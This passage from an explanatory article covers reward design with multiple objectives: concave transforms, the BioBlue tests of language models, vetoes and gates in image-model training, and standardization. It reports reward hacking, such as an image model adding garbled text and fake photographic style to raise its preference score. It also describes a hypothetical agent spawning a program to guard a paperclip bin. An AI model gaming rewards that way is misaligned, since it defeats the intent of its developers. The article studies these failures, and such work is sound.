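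Even with diminishing returns, a high score on one reward can compensate too much for a low score on another. Pihlakas and colleagues give the example of left and right shoes. Ten left shoes are useless without any right ones, yet the logarithmic sum gives them 2.40 and gives one complete pair only 1.39. For goods like these, taking the lower of the two numbers would be more accurate.

### Language models with two targets

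*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models follow these principles in situations described in text. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did four tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps per task. The tasks were to keep a quantity near a target despite random changes, to do the same for two independent quantities, to split at most 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, and to harvest a resource without depleting it. After every step, the model saw the current state and a reward that followed the appropriate curve for the task.

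Both models mostly succeeded with one target but often failed with two, usually after a period of acting correctly. In one run, a quantity was already about 300 units above its target when GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to it, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. In one run of the third task, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its units fairly evenly between the two goals, but by step 11 it was giving all 10 to one of them. It continued until the totals were 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to keep the goals balanced helped a lot, although GPT-4o mini still failed in some runs.

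Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models fall back on maximizing a single goal, perhaps because their own training added rewards without diminishing returns. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that a model copies the pattern of its recent actions, and several runs fit this well. In the run with the balancing hint, GPT-4o mini's allocations to the first goal went 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and then stayed at 0. In the harvesting task it kept repeating 2, 3, 4, a pattern that doesn't maximize anything.

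The paper presents examples of failures instead of overall scores. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages would hide the failures because the failures begin at different steps and favor different goals. That is a good reason not to average the totals, but the share of runs that failed would still be informative. Both models are also much weaker than those in use in late 2026. More importantly, the researchers showed the models concave rewards but did not train them on such rewards, so the results don't show whether that training would prevent the failures.

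### Vetoes and gates

Some systems restrict when a reward counts, instead of changing its shape. *GDPO*'s conditional rewards, which pay for brevity only when an answer is correct, are one example. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, describe a more elaborate system for training image generators. It has three rewards:

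- a preference score from a model trained on human votes between pairs of images;
- a faithfulness score, which is the share of the requested details that appear in the image;
- a constraint score for leaving out things the user would not want.

Optimizing the preference score alone made it rise while the images stopped improving and then got worse. The researchers examined 205 failures of a model trained on all three rewards and found two recurring exploits. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each exploit and used the detectors as vetoes. With z as the standardized preference score and v equal to 1 when a relevant detector finds an exploit, the score becomes

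$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image with a preference score of 2 gets 0 instead if it contains garbled text. Avoiding garbled text earns no bonus, so the model can't earn reward just by satisfying the detectors.

Gates determine which rewards and detectors apply to a prompt. The constraint score counts only when the user seems to want a literal result. Extra flowers in an Impressionist landscape, for example, are a reasonable artistic choice. The photograph detector does not apply to prompts that ask for a photograph.

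The table shows how often images from the trained model beat those from the original FLUX.2-dev, according to an AI judge. The columns are for two preference models, one trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena website and an older public one called PickScore.

| Design | Arena model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint score on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Constraint score behind a gate | 64.2% | 58.1% |
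| Gate, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Gate, with detectors as vetoes on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Gate, with detectors as vetoes where relevant | 63.5% | 57.1% |

Vetoes worked much better than adding the detectors' scores to the total, but the model trained with vetoes was no better on average than the one trained without detectors. It won more of its comparisons through faithfulness and clean text, and fewer through composition. Averaging the weights of the two models gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%. In blind human votes on Arena, the averaged model was rated 1,202 and the original 1,133. Ban and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between them may be noise.

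This rule is weaker than the word "veto" suggests. An image with garbled text can still get a preference score of 0, which is average, and outrank a clean image with a score of −0.5 if the two are otherwise equal. The veto has no effect if the flawed image's preference score was already negative. The detectors also recognize only exploits that someone has already noticed.

### What a ceiling leaves unsolved

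A common objection to bounded goals is that an agent can always become more certain of having reached them. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for having 100 paperclips in a bin and 0 otherwise. If it is 99% sure that they are there, guarding the bin could raise the probability to 99.99% and the expected reward by 0.0099. The ceiling on the reward keeps this gain small but not zero, and an agent with no other goals has no reason to forgo it. Designers can give the agent several goals with diminishing returns, so that its effort is almost always better spent elsewhere. This works if guarding the bin takes time or resources away from the other goals, but not if the agent can start a separate program to guard the bin using almost no time or resources. The program's side effects could count against the agent's other goals, but only if those goals cover the side effects that matter.

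Flattening also weakens the learning signal. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the reference and 0.018 four points away on either side, so a model learns slowly from responses that are much better or much worse than the reference. This is partly intended above the reference, because Fu and colleagues found high scores unreliable, but it is a drawback below the reference, which the log-sigmoid avoids. Fu and colleagues also tried a curve that starts slowly and rises later. It produced lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later, which suggests that the position of the steep part matters as much as the ceiling.

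That position is a choice, and it can reverse a ranking. In the first example, ln(1 + x) put the scores (4, 4) ahead of (10, 0). If 100 were added to every score, the lopsided response would win, by 9.32 to 9.31. It would also win, by 9 to 8, if each original score were capped at 9. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking under a plain sum.

Wang and colleagues make the reference less arbitrary by basing it on actual responses, though the designer still has to decide what score is good enough. For harmlessness, they used the score of a polite refusal. When training for helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. Using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than applying no transform. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off before the model has learned much, and if it is too high,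 the transform is nearly a straight line and has little effect. When they combined the rewards, they adjusted the references instead of the weights, since lowering the reference for one reward shifts training toward the other.

None of these transforms corrects a reward that measures the wrong thing. A response that reaches the ceiling by flattering the reader gets the same reward as one that reaches it by being useful. A faulty component can also do more damage when high scores on other components can't make up for it. Suppose a safety scorer wrongly rates every detailed medical answer 6 points below the reference. The log-sigmoid of that score is about −6, and no other component can rise above 0, so accuracy and clarity can't offset the error. With a plain sum, a high helpfulness score could have outweighed the error, but with the log-sigmoid, training would steer the model away from detailed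 medical answers.

### When a satisfied reward regains its influence

A ceiling limits a reward's influence only if later steps don't rescale the reward. Suppose response A scores 1 point above the reference on helpfulness and 4 above on safety, while B scores 0 and 6. Both are safe enough, and A is more helpful. After the sigmoid, A's scores are 0.731 and 0.982, and B's are 0.500 and 0.998, so A has the higher total, 1.71 to 1.50.

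If the program then standardizes each reward separately, as GDPO does, A gets 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and B gets the reverse. The responses tie, although A's lead in helpfulness is about 15 times B's lead in safety. The responses differ little in safety because that reward has leveled off, but standardization makes this small difference count as much as the difference in helpfulness. Range normalization has the same effect.

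Adding the transformed rewards first and standardizing only the total keeps A ahead. But if every response is close to the ceiling on every reward, standardizing still turns trivial differences into full-sized training signals. For example, totals of 1.980 and 1.985 become −1 and 1. Under DreamerV3's rule of never dividing by less than 1, they would become −0.0025 and 0.0025, so the model would learn almost nothing from the difference between two responses that are both good enough.
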